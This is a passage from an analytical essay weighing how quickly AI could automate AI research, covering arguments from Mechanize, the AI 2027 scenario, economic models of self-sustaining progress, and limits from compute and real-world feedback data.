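Erdil and Barnett then founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company builds training environments for AI, so it stands to gain if developers believe that agents need many more of them. Mechanize makes a similar argument about the first step in AI 2027. It argues that an AI could write nearly all of a company's code without replacing its software engineers, who also plan projects, coordinate with colleagues and keep large systems working for years. To automate the profession, Mechanize believes, developers will first need much richer training environments that test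 those skills as well as coding. Amodei's concession to Patel about design documents supports the same conclusion.

AI 2027 partly answers this objection by defining a superhuman coder as one that matches the best engineer at every coding task, including any that would otherwise hold up the rest. This makes the milestone hard to reach but doesn't establish how long it will take. The definition also covers only coding, so it doesn't address Mechanize's point about the rest of an engineer's job.

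The evidence from Anthropic is a better reply. Research seems to have sped up substantially while AI still does badly at a lot of messy work, so AI doesn't need every ability of a human researcher to be useful. Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger against the later steps. A company can make a lot of progress with agents that do most of the coding and people who do the rest, but the scenario's most dramatic predictions depend on people no longer being a bottleneck.

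Jaffe and Sherburn put rough numbers on this, using an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9%, but they leave out gains from choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate from TasteVal that better choices could make experiments about 15% more productive per point. With this gain included, progress sustains itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI runs the entire laboratory.

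But if a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all if experiments take more than about 30% of spending. So the remaining human work matters a great deal, even when most of the work is automated. Erdil and Barnett would predict something close to this, although the result comes from extrapolating small experiments and Jaffe and Sherburn call it naive.

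Experts disagreed about the likely outcome before this evidence appeared. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who expected fully automated research and others who saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's assessment makes the second view look much harder to defend.

### Compute and data

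A fully automated laboratory would still need chips. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

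These remarks are consistent, because a company uses compute both to train its final model and to find out how to train it. If better algorithms produce most of the gains, the company may not need a much larger final training run, but it still has to test thousands of ideas to find the few that work. Faster researchers will come up with more ideas than the company can test. They can partly get around this by choosing better experiments, which is why the results of TasteVal matter so much, or by trying ideas on small models first. However, some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and the company can only find out which by running the large experiments.

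Companies are also buying more chips. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that growth alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year. Limited compute therefore slows the feedback loop between AI and research but doesn't stop it. Because compute is growing, a company whose research is speeding up also can't assume that its AI researchers caused all of the speedup.

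The need for real-world data is a different kind of limit, and it affects the missing abilities more directly. An automated researcher can tell within hours whether a new method makes a model better at predicting text or fixing software. To improve a contract reviewer, it first needs a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn took away the score, the models usually built their own test. Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score badly, and a laboratory that relied on a bad test would quickly make its model better at the wrong thing.

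Automated researchers might find methods that need far less feedback. For example, if they worked out how to make models learn on the job as people do, an agent that reviews contracts could pick up a company's unwritten knowledge in its first few weeks. That would be the strongest support for this version of the coding-first view, because one discovery would improve many kinds of work. Nobody knows whether such a method is close, and agents have so far mostly tuned and combined existing techniques, so they may not find it.

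Without a discovery like that, researchers have to wait for real-world results. If it takes six months to learn whether cancelling a contract was a mistake, researchers who work ten times as fast still get only two rounds of results a year. They could run many trials at once, or study old contracts whose outcomes companies already know. But a company's records show only what happened after the decision it made. If it renewed a contract and nothing went wrong, the records can't show whether it could have safely cancelled.
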